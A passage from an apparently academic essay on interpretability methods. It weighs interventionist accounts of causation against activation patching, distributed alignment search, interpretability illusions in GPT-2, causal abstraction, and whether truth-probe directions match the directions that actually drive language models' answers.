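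This argument makes weaker assumptions than Kim's. It assumes only that P is one of the effect's causes, not that P is sufficient for it. It also does not assume that effects with two sufficient causes are rare. Interventionism can accommodate such effects, as when one neuron sets off two others and either of these can set off a fourth, because an experimenter could still intervene on each of the two separately, which is impossible with a score and its activations.

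In *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, Baumgartner treats the result as a reason to doubt one of the premises, perhaps Woodward's theory or the claim that M and P are distinct. He does not conclude that higher-level causes are impossible.

In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011), Woodward replies that such arguments hold the wrong things fixed. He argues in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022) that an intervention on a higher-level variable also changes its lower-level realizer to match, and that the realizer is not a confounder. Air pressure is a confounder in the barometer example because it affects the needle and the storm separately. The activations make up the score rather than acting on it as a separate cause, so by arithmetic the same activations must give the same score.

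Baumgartner objects that relaxing the definitions would allow higher-level causes without giving anyone a way to find them. Every change in M comes with a change in P, and the change in P could account for the whole effect, so an experiment would have the same result whether or not M had any causal influence. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) continue the dispute in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, where they build what they consider the strongest interventionist exclusion argument so far and then propose a new way around it.

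Baumgartner seems right that no experiment could reveal an influence of the score beyond that of the activations. But interpretability researchers rarely need such an experiment. They want to know which of the countless properties that supervene on the activations later layers respond to, and experiments can help with that. Many different changes to h lower the score by 2. If they all have the same effect on the answer, the score is a good variable for explaining it. If some flip the answer and others don't, "lowering the score by 2" has no definite effect, and researchers need a different variable to explain the answer.

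### Programming without making a difference

In *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem* (2017), Pettit answered List and Menzies by relating their notion of difference-making to his own notion of programming. A higher-level property programs for an effect if its actual realizer gives rise to the effect and any other possible realizer would have done so too. A property that programs for an effect also makes a difference to it if the property's absence programs for the effect's absence.

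Programming is therefore a weaker relation than difference-making. Scarlet programs for Sophie's peck, because any scarlet target would have made her peck. But it does not make a difference to whether she pecks, because other reds would also have made her do so. The same goes for any property that is more specific than it needs to be. If a "false" feature programs for the answer "False", so does having that feature together with one for Spain. Choosing the better explanation of the answer still requires proportionality.

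Programming, the weaker relation, handles backups better than difference-making does. In the earlier example, component a has a backup b that switches on only if a is off. When a is on, it produces the output, and its being on programs for that output. But its being on does not make a difference in List and Menzies' sense, because b would have produced the output if a had been off.

A more damaging objection is that constancy across realizers is neither necessary nor sufficient for causal relevance. It is not necessary because striking a match can cause it to light even though some strikes are too gentle to do so. Pettit's phrase "or at least most of them" allows for such cases but makes the condition somewhat vague. The three-unit network shows that constancy is not sufficient. The output would be 9 whatever format the chip used to store the idle unit's 5, but only because the output never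 depended on that unit.

This objection defeats any version of program explanation that relies on constancy alone. Pettit's own definitions also require a realizer to give rise to the effect. For neural networks, whether a feature provides a program explanation depends mostly on that requirement.

### When a decoded feature programs for a behaviour

Take a feature that consists in the activations at some layer having one of a set of patterns, such as all those with a score above a threshold. On a given run, the feature programs for a behaviour if

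- the activations had the feature and the model produced the behaviour;
- every activation pattern with the feature would have led to the behaviour, in the circumstances that the explanation takes for granted;
- each pattern would have done so through later operations that depend on the very activations that make up the feature, as the actual pattern did.

Every pattern with the feature must lead to the behaviour through some route the model uses. If patterns without the feature would not have produced the behaviour, the feature also makes a difference.

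"Black" can meet this condition in the Othello position described earlier, where Black is to move and C0 is legal because E2 is black. Given whose turn it is and where the other discs are, every pattern of activations in which E2 is black is one in which E2 is "mine". Later neurons respond to "mine", so every such pattern favours C0. A white disc on E2 would not, so "black" makes a difference too. It doesn't matter that no neuron responds to colour as such, just as it doesn't matter that squareness never pushes on the rim. The evidence supports only "nearly every pattern", since edits to the board still left a few errors.

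The idle unit that holds i + j cannot meet the condition, because the total unit's value is not part of what it is for the idle unit to hold 5. The two values merely go together, and no route leads from the idle unit to the output. On every normal run where the idle unit holds 5 and the copy unit holds 4, their values do guarantee that the total unit holds 9, and the total unit produces the output of 9. But the idle unit would program for the output only if "ensuring" covered any reliable connection. So although program explanation can give a derived feature an explanatory role, it cannot do so for a feature the model does not use.

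A feature that matches the behaviour only on the probe's training data is a harder test. Suppose a model answers "False" exactly when activation h₁ is above 0, whatever the value of activation h₂. In the statements used to train the probe, h₂ always happens to equal h₁. If the probe's weights start out equal, training doesn't favour either activation, so the probe might end up with the score 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ and a threshold of 0.

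| Statement | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, false | 1 | 1 | 1 | false | "False" |
| Training, true | −1 | −1 | −1 | true | "True" |
| New, true | −1 | 3 | 1 | false | "True" |
| New, false | 1 | −3 | −1 | true | "False" |

On the training data, every pattern with a positive score leads to "False" through h₁, which the model actually uses. The feature fails only when the circumstances include patterns such as (−1, 3), which has a positive score but leads to "True".

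This feature has a weaker claim to explain the answer than "black" does, although "black" also fails if the turn is allowed to vary. An explanation that cites "black" can hold the turn fixed, because whose turn it is can stay the same while a disc changes colour. With the turn fixed, E2 cannot be black without being "mine". But nothing in the model keeps h₂ equal to h₁ when the score changes. Starting from (1, 1), lowering h₁ to −3 brings the score down to −1 and flips the answer, while lowering h₂ to −3 gives the same score and leaves the answer unchanged. The match between h₁ and h₂ is an accident of the training sample, so an explanation of what the model did on a particular run cannot assume it.

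New statements in which the two activations differ would expose the problem, but steering along the probe's direction might not. Adding 2 to both activations turns (−1, −1) into (1, 1), and the answer changes from "True" to "False", as the probe predicts, but the change in h₁ alone causes this.

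## When an edit changes behaviour by a route the model does not use

In the last example, steering along the probe's direction changed two activations, and the model responded only to the one it relied on in its normal runs. But an edit can also change the model's behaviour through something that plays no part in any normal run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network small enough to show how this happens.

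### A direction made of two idle parts

The network turns a number x into three hidden values and outputs a weighted sum of them:

hidden values = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The output always equals x, because the third value carries the input through. The first value also equals x, but it has no effect on the output, like the pair unit in the three-unit network. The second value is 0 for every input, although its weight is 2. Makelov and colleagues call the first value causally disconnected and the second dormant.

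An interchange intervention need not copy a whole unit. It can copy only the part of an activation that lies along some direction v of length 1:

h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

The base run is the one being edited, and the source run supplies the new value. Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 3 and v is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The activations are (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3), and their components along v are 1/√2 and 3/√2. The edit therefore adds √2v = (1, 1, 0) to the base activations, which become (2, 1, 1). The output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

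| Copied from the run on 3 into the run on 1 | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First value | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

Copying along v has the same effect as copying the third value, but it works by combining two idle values. The first differs between the two runs, which gives the edit something to copy, and the second passes the change on to the output. In a normal run, nothing passes from the first value to the second. A probe could also read x perfectly from the position along v, so decoding and editing would both wrongly suggest that the network carries its input in that direction.

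### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Earlier work had found that some attention heads send the name movers a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, which leads them to copy the other name. Replacing this signal with the one from a sentence with the names in the opposite order should make GPT-2 give "John" a higher probability than "Mary".

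They searched for the signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that copying activations along it changes the output as intended. They first searched the 3,072 neurons of the layer 8 MLP, to which earlier work had assigned no significant role in the task. They also searched the residual stream after that layer, the running total to which every component adds its output.

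The MLP's 3,072 activations affect the rest of GPT-2 only through a matrix that turns them into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on the rest of the model. The researchers could therefore split the trained direction into a part that affects the matrix's output and a part that does not. They made a similar split for the residual stream, based on what the name movers read.

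| What the patch copied | Reduction in the margin for the right name | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part the matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

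Copying along the MLP direction removed almost half of GPT-2's margin for the right name, yet copying the whole MLP activation slightly increased that margin. The MLP direction also lost most of its effect when the researchers removed the part that the MLP's output matrix ignores. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect in the same test.

Overfitting to particular sentences cannot explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates. The best evidence that the result does not reflect anything the MLP had learned comes from a control in which the researchers trained a direction in an MLP with random weights and added the change it produced to the real layer's output. This reduced the margin more than the direction in the real MLP did.

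"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" reports a similar pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Copying activations along a trained direction could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared when the patch kept only the part of the direction that the next matrix reads. The paper also shows that such patches are closely related to editing facts through a small change to an MLP's weights. This may explain why such edits work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

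### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call these results interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had helped to develop DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the results as ordinary facts about the geometry of activations. Activations usually vary in some directions that have no effect on later steps, so a direction that the network does use may also have a component with no such effect.

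They argue that the test for illusions would classify even the third value in the small network as an illusion. The part of (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and copying along this vector has only 20% of the original effect. However, the vector's length is about 0.45, and the copying formula assumes a length of 1. Rescaling the vector to length 1 restores the full effect.

But rescaling doesn't fix the test in this network. The output responds to only one direction, (0, 2, 1), so the readable parts of (1, 1, 0)/√2 and the third value are identical once both are scaled to length 1, and the test can't distinguish them. It is more useful in GPT-2, where the matrix reads 768 dimensions.

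A deeper difficulty is that the small network can equally be described as using v. Makelov and colleagues show in an appendix that its hidden layer can be described with three new coordinates, the first of which is the position along v. As in the original description, one coordinate carries the input to the output, one varies but has no effect, and one would have an effect but never varies. In the new description, the position along v is the coordinate that carries the input, and the original third value is a mixture.

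Woodward's account requires an intervention to leave the output's other causes unchanged. The edit along v meets this requirement if those causes are the positions along the two remaining new coordinates, but not if they are the original hidden values, because the edit switches on the second value, which affects the output by itself. The network's arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either list of variables.

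In GPT-2, the simpler explanation is that this MLP has no part in the task. Makelov and colleagues point out that a description in which the MLP direction carried the signal would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, although attention heads and MLPs seem to do different jobs. If the MLP instead contained two signals about the names that normally cancel, then nearly every MLP between two communicating components would probably contain such a pair, and so would an MLP with random weights.

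Wu and colleagues also object to how the experiments are interpreted. They consider a change in only 4.2% of predictions a null result, given that GPT-2 gets about 91.6% of the sentences right. The margin can also mislead, because a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the margin without changing the answer. But Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so patching three components that each account for half the margin would reliably change the prediction. This seems right, so a low rate of changed predictions can't by itself rule out a role for the MLP. The null result from copying the whole MLP activation is better evidence against one.

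The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model give the other answer, so its success is weak evidence about how the model stores facts.

The two groups mostly agree about where GPT-2 stores the signal. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, copying along a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 gave the intended answer about 70% of the time, compared with 4% for the MLP. The groups disagree about whether to call the MLP direction an illusion. Editing along that direction certainly changed GPT-2's output, but it would be a mistake to infer that GPT-2's normal answers depend on the same route.

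### Causal abstraction

DAS belongs to a broader framework called causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use it to describe many interpretability methods in common terms, including activation patching, sparse autoencoders and steering. A claim that a network runs a certain algorithm has three parts:

- The high-level model is the algorithm, written as variables and rules for computing each from the others.
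- The alignment map φ turns the network's activations into new coordinates, and assigns some of these to each variable of the algorithm.
- The two must agree under interchange interventions. Copying a variable's coordinates from a source run into a base run must change the network's output exactly as copying the variable itself changes the algorithm's output.

The earlier test of the three-unit network fits this pattern. The high-level model computes S = i + j and then outputs S + k. The map φ leaves the units as they are and assigns S to the pair unit. This alignment fails because copying S left the output at 9 instead of changing it to 12.

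Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of base and source pairs on which the network's output matches the algorithm's. A score of 100% means that the algorithm predicts the network's behaviour under all the interventions tested.

A variable need not line up with particular neurons, so DAS looks for the map instead of assuming one. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the basic step, in which the researcher rotates the base and source activations into new coordinates, swaps the chosen coordinates and rotates back. If the columns of V are the directions for those coordinates, the edited activation is

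h′ = h_base + VVᵀ(h_source − h_base)

With a single direction, this is the formula that produced (2, 1, 1). The network then finishes running, and training adjusts only the rotation to bring its output closer to the algorithm's.

This search can find structure that tests of single neurons miss. Wu and colleagues cite a small network that classifies two pairs of objects as alike if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The network follows a simple two-step algorithm exactly, but only in directions spread across several neurons. However, training rewards any direction that produces the right output, whether or not the network normally uses it.

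### Matching any network to any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction does not say how complicated φ may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, given four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Each layer's activations differ for every input, so no information is lost.
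- At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough parts in the right order to line up with the algorithm's steps.

The assumptions suggest why this is possible. If the activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can compute any variable from them. After the swap, the map can turn the new coordinates into whichever activation leads to the output the algorithm requires. The map then performs the computation that the algorithm was supposed to describe.

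A similar problem arises for computation in general. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if running a program is defined loosely enough, it becomes trivial to say that a physical system runs one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that philosophers have expected stricter requirements, such as causal or counterfactual ones, to block these arguments. The theorem shows that agreement under interchange interventions is not a strict enough requirement if any map is allowed.

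Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using invertible neural networks for φ. When the task was to compare two pairs of objects, the most flexible maps scored over 80% even for a network with random weights. When the task was to complete sentences with the right name, they scored 100% for randomly weighted language models, which cannot do the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network does the task. They suggest that the map itself had learned part of the task.

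A powerful alignment map can perform a computation that the network never performs, as the non-linear probes of Othello-GPT may have done. Requiring an intervention does not solve this problem if the intervention itself contains a trained network.

### Restricting the map

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as the rotations in DAS. In the largest language model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the most flexible maps came close to a perfect score from the start of training, whereas linear maps did so only after the model had learned the task. A good test should behave as the linear maps did, although they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. But a network may store some variables in a non-linear form, which linear maps would miss. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to choose how complex the map should be.

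Another remedy is to require that the map work on new inputs. The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited sample. When Sutter and colleagues tested the map for the name task on names not in its training data, it failed. Wu and colleagues also require tests on new examples.

Both requirements are useful, but they are not enough together, since the MLP direction in GPT-2 was linear and worked on new names and templates. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general problem. In its hypothetical example, a neuron added to an English language model records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine, but has no outgoing connections. The model already has another direction that controls whether it writes "is" or "are". By copying the subject's gender along a direction halfway between the two, a researcher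 can change the verb from singular to plural, as if the model used gender to choose the verb. The paper calls this a parasite feature and reports that DAS found such features in real models on tasks about grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The maps in these experiments were linear, though slightly more flexible than rotations.

The model's ordinary behaviour counts against the algorithm in the gender example, since without the edit it still writes "the woman is". But this check does not always help. In the three-unit network, take the new coordinates

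(pair unit, total unit − pair unit, copy unit)

and assign S to the first of them. On (2, 3, 4), the units hold 5, 9 and 4, so the coordinates are (5, 4, 4). Copying S = 8 from (2, 6, 4) gives (8, 4, 4). Turning these coordinates back into units gives 8, 12 and 4, and the output is 12.

For every pair of inputs, the same edit now gives the source's i + j plus the base's k. The algorithm that failed with the original units now scores 100%, although the output still does not depend on the pair unit. The map is linear, works on all 1,000 inputs and is consistent with the network's ordinary behaviour. Allowing only rotations would exclude this map, but the example with hidden values (x, 0, x) shows that rotations can mislead too.

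The way DAS is trained adds to the problem. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask why copying a trained direction often changes the output more than copying the whole activation. On one benchmark, the typical effect was two to three times as large. They show that the effects of copying perpendicular parts of an activation approximately add up to the effect of copying all of it, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if copying the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

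In the small network of Makelov and colleagues, copying the whole hidden state from the run on 3 into the run on 1 raises the output by 2. Copying only the part along the best single direction raises it by about 4.2, to a value that neither input produces, and copying the rest would lower it by about 2.2. Training that rewards a larger effect favours such directions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect that the network produces, most of the excess disappeared. So a larger effect is not better evidence that the network uses a direction.

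### Which interventions test use?

Millière and Buckner think interventions are a more rigorous way than probing to find out what networks represent. To count as evidence, a change in behaviour should fit the hypothesis, and it should not have the simpler explanation that the edit pushed the activations away from those the model encountered in training. The second condition excludes the edit that produced (2, 1, 1), because the second value is 0 for every input.

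Many interventions would fail a strict version of this condition. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that a wide range of methods produce activations outside the network's natural range. It distinguishes harmless departures from pernicious ones, which can activate otherwise inactive routes. In (2, 1, 1), the change to the first value is harmless because the output does not depend on it, but the change to the second is misleading.

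An edit can be a good test without staying within the natural range. Some edits to Othello-GPT were informative because they produced boards that no game could reach. An unusual combination of familiar parts can show that the network applies a general rule. The danger of a misleading result is greater when the edit gives a later step a kind of input that it never normally receives.

Staying within the natural range is not sufficient either. In the three-unit network, the edited units hold 8, 12 and 4, exactly their values on (2, 6, 4), so the network is in a normal state. But an edit that reproduces another input's activations provides little more evidence than changing the input would. It confirms that i + j, a property of the input, matters to the output, but not that the pair unit carries this sum.

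A better test separates the part of the edit that supplies the information from the part that changes the output. The edit above raised the pair unit from 5 to 8 and the total unit from 9 to 12. Raising only the pair unit leaves the output at 9, and raising only the total unit changes it to 12. The researcher used the pair unit to decide how large a change to make, but only the change to the total unit affected the output. Splitting the MLP direction in GPT-2 into readable and ignored parts is the same kind of test. Such a test requires an independent reason to treat the parts as separate, such as the weights that connect them to later steps.

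Copying the whole component is a useful comparison because it involves no training. An effect that appears only for a trained direction needs further support, although it may still be real, since signals within the component could cancel when the whole component is copied. A control with random weights can show whether the method would have found an effect anyway. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching where all the information for later steps must pass, such as the residual stream at a given position, because an edit there is less likely to open a route around the normal one.

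The most convincing evidence that a model uses a direction comes from tracing which components write to it and which read it. For the residual-stream direction that DAS found in GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues calculated, without training on the model's answers, which direction would most strongly shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, where 1 means identical and random directions would typically score about 0.03. They also found that the heads already known to send the signal write to the DAS direction. An edit along it therefore changes something that one known part of GPT-2 produces and another responds to in normal runs.

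These results support a narrower version of Millière and Buckner's optimism. Interventions can test whether a model uses a feature, which probes cannot, but a trained intervention shares some weaknesses with a trained probe. Training can link a direction that separates the inputs to another that changes the output. To show that the network itself links the two directions, researchers need evidence about the route between them.

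## Truth probes: the best direction for reading and the directions that drive answers

By 2023, several research groups had found directions in language models' activations that separate true statements from false ones like "Lyon is in Spain." Editing the activations along some of these directions also changed the models' answers. But the direction that best separates the statements is usually not the one that changes the answers most. Anyone who explains a model's answers by citing its "truth direction" therefore has to specify which direction they mean.

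### Early truth probes

The first truth probes often failed on new kinds of statement, such as those containing "not", so they may have detected something that only correlated with truth in their training data. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, investigated this with simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words. They first swapped activations between prompts that differed by one city name. The activations at the end of the statement were among those that affected whether LLaMA-2 models answered "TRUE" or "FALSE", so Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on them.

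Such probes might detect how plausible a text is rather than whether it is true. For statements like "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'", truth had a correlation of 0.95 with the probability that the largest model gave the text. The correlation was −0.89 for the negated versions, because the model gives familiar pairings a high probability whether or not the sentence contains "not". Marks and Tegmark therefore also trained probes on texts that stated no facts and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes classified the plain translations well but did worse than chance on some datasets where the true statements were not generally the more plausible ones. Probes trained on true and false statements generalised much better in the larger models, which suggests that these models encode something about truth beyond plausibility. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that this could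 still be a property closely related to truth, such as being commonly believed.

*Truth is universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) handles negation by separating the part of the activations that depends on whether a statement is true from the part that depends on whether it is negated.

Marks and Tegmark also compared two ways of choosing a direction. One was logistic regression, the method behind the falsehood probe described earlier. The other subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. They added each direction to the activations for false translations and subtracted it from the activations for true ones. A score of 0 means the answers did not change, and 1 means the model treated false statements as true, or true ones as false, as confidently as it treats statements that really are true or false.

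| Training texts | Direction | 13B model: false to true | 13B model: true to false | 70B model: false to true | 70B model: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Statements about cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Likely and unlikely endings | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
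| Likely and unlikely endings | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Truth probes trained by different methods classified the translations about equally well. But in the smaller model, the difference-of-means direction for cities had about five times as much effect on the model's answers as the logistic regression direction. In the larger model, the two directions had similar effects.

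In the last row, a direction for likely endings changed many answers about truth, although probes trained on the same texts were unreliable guides to truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and plausibility had a correlation of 0.95 in the test statements. Changing a model's answers about truth is therefore not enough to show that a direction represents truth.

### Why a good probe uses activations that carry no signal

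Neuroscientists had already explained how two directions can classify equally well and still differ so much. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which one channel records a signal plus noise and another records only that noise.

For a falsehood probe, let s be 1 for false statements and −1 for true ones, and let d be noise that is equally often 3 and −3. The first activation is h₁ = s + d, and the second is h₂ = d.

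| Statement | d | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| True | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| False | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| True | −3 | −4 | −3 | −1 |

The sign of h₁ alone gives the wrong label for two of the four statements, because the noise is larger than the signal. The best probe, with weights w = (1, −1), subtracts h₂ from h₁, which cancels the noise and classifies every statement correctly. h₂ is the same for true and false statements, but someone who looked at the weights might conclude that both activations encode falsehood to the same degree.

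Haufe and colleagues call the probe's weights a filter, since they amplify the signal and suppress everything else. They contrast this with the pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. Here the pattern is (1, 0). One can compute it from the filter with the covariance matrix of the activations, Σ_h, which records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together:

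Σ_h w = (10 × 1 − 9 × 1, 9 × 1 − 9 × 1) = (1, 0)

The average activation is (1, 0) for false statements and (−1, 0) for true ones, so the pattern points along the difference of the class means.

This is true in general for a standard classifier, Fisher's linear discriminant. Its direction is w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference of the class means and Σ_W is the covariance within each class. The total covariance is Σ_W plus a term for the gap between the classes, π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ, where π is the share of examples in one class. Multiplying this by w gives

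Σ_h w = (1 + π(1 − π) ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ) Δμ

The expression in brackets is just a number, so the result is proportional to Δμ. (The example above is a limiting case, because its noise cancels perfectly and Σ_W has no inverse.)

The difference can be large. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels and trained classifiers to detect a signal whose true pattern they knew. The classifiers' filters had correlations of only 0.44 to 0.76 with the true pattern, while the patterns the researchers computed from those filters had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. Training the classifiers to keep their weights small or mostly zero brought the filters closer to the true pattern but did not eliminate the difference.

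### What the network reads is a further question

The pattern shows only where the signal is. Like the filter, it doesn't show what the network uses. Suppose one network answers "False" whenever h₁ is above 0, and another whenever h₁ − h₂ is above 0. If both have the activations in the table, they have the same best probe and the same pattern.

In the first network, h₂ has no effect on the answer, but in the second, raising h₂ from 3 to 5 in the top row changes the answer from "False" to "True". So an activation that carries no information about truth by itself can still be a cause of the answer, because the network uses it to remove noise. Because the second network computes exactly the probe's score, the filter is the right direction to cite for that network.

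We can tell these networks apart without inspecting their weights by comparing the probe's accuracy with the model's, or by comparing steering directions. The first network gets two of the four statements wrong, so a probe that is much more accurate than the model is some evidence that the model doesn't read the probe's direction. For steering, a push of length 1 along the pattern changes what the first network reads by 1, while a push of the same length along the filter changes it by about 0.71. In the second network, the pattern again gives a change of 1, but the filter gives about 1.41.

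The two pushes also differ in whether they produce realistic activations. Adding (2, 0) to the activations (2, 3) of a true statement gives (4, 3), the activations of a false one. Adding (2, −2) gives (4, 1), which no statement produces. Steering along a filter can therefore put the network in a state that never occurs in normal runs, with the risks described in the last section.

Patterns also have a weakness, which Haufe and colleagues point out. If two processes are correlated, the pattern for one will also include channels that reflect the other. If the true statements in a dataset are also more plausible than the false ones, the difference between the two groups' means will contain plausibility as well as truth. This may be what happened when a direction for likely endings changed answers about truth.

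### From the best probe to the mean difference

Marks and Tegmark's comparison has a flaw. They scaled each direction so that adding it would move the probe's score from that of the average false statement to that of the average true one. In the example above, this gives a push of (2, 0) along the pattern, in either direction, but only (1, −1) along the filter. The logistic regression push can never be longer than the mean-difference push, so its weaker effect may be partly due to its size.

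Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, make a fairer comparison. They also test the directions in between, with the formula

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where I is the identity matrix. As λ grows, the direction takes less account of the noise and moves towards the mean difference. They measure λ in units of τ, the average variance per dimension within a class. In the two-activation example, τ is 9 and the direction changes as follows:

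| λ | Direction |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | (1, −1), the filter |
| τ | (2, −1) |
| 10τ | (11, −1) |
| Very large | (1, 0), the mean difference |

Sadeghi and Becker compare the directions at steering strengths that disturb the model by the same small amount, so that no direction comes out best merely by disturbing it more. They measure the disturbance by how much steering changes the model's next-word predictions after neutral sentences, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) averaged over 200 sentences.

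The study covers LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The truthfulness probe had to separate true from false answers to questions, and the steering effect was the change in the model's margin between the true answer and the best false one. The sentiment probe had to separate positive from negative restaurant and business reviews, and steering had to make positive words more likely.

The table shows where each use worked best. The last two columns give the steering effect of the direction at λ = τ, which is at or near the best probe, as a percentage of the mean difference's effect. The final column comes from a control that matched the probing and steering texts more closely.

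| Concept and model | Best for probing | Best for steering | Steering effect at τ | With matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 3τ | 32τ | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 100% | 54% |

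In every row, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was, and this remained true with matched texts. It is less certain how much the choice of direction matters. For example, the 130% for Gemma arose mainly because the mean difference steered much more weakly in the control.

Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. The best directions for steering were nearer the mean difference than the best directions for probing in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness in an early layer of LLaMA, where the mean difference did not steer the model. Their criterion allowed the best ranges for probing and steering to overlap, but they overlapped in only four of the 59 cases. The 59 cases are not independent, since they come from three models and two concepts, but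 they do show that the result is not limited to one layer.

A direction can be a poor probe and still be an effective way to change a model's behaviour. The contrast is sharpest in Gemma. A true answer scored higher than a false one along its mean difference for truthfulness only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but steering along the same direction still moved the model's answers towards the truth.

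These results suggest that later layers are more like the first network in the example, which does not subtract the noise, than the second. Sadeghi and Becker predicted the effect of each push by assuming that only the part along the mean difference affects behaviour. Their predictions correctly located the best steering directions in all six cases but underestimated several of the effects, particularly in Gemma, so the models also respond to something outside the mean difference.

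The study measures steering by changes in margins, which can occur without changing the model's answer. It also uses directions calculated from a formula instead of trained probes. The mean difference is a better candidate than the filter for what the model's ordinary answers depend on, because it is the average difference between true and false statements in normal runs. However, steering alone cannot establish whether those answers depend on it.

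### Taking a truth probe apart

A single direction may also combine parts that the model uses with parts it does not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate the two kinds of parts in Gemma-2-9B. They instructed the model to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true or false, and read its activations at layer 20 just before it answered.

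Tiwari and colleagues used the truth direction of Bürger and colleagues, obtained by predicting the activations from each statement's truth and from whether it was negated. This makes it closer to what Haufe and colleagues call a pattern than to a filter. It separated true from false statements almost perfectly. Tiwari and colleagues decided against a logistic regression probe because its most important features depended on a training setting. Across the values they tried, the overlap between the top 30 features fell as low as 7%, although accuracy stayed at 98% or more. An explanation based on such a probe's weights would change with the researcher's arbitrary choice of that setting.

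If an SAE's directions are dᵢ and their current strengths are fᵢ, the probe's score splits into contributions from the individual features:

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

Tiwari and colleagues ranked 16,384 features in two ways. The first ranking used the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. The second used gradients to estimate how much a small change in the feature's strength would alter the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings. This is far more than the 0.02 expected by chance, but most of the features closest to the probe's direction were not among those that the answer was most sensitive to.

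The researchers then removed groups of features by subtracting their contributions from the activations, and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing 16 features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The model always gave a valid "True" or "False", so these changes don't reflect a general breakdown.

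The effect of removing shared features peaked at 31% when 96 were removed and fell to 10% when 126 were removed, because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way.

### Does the choice of features decide the result?

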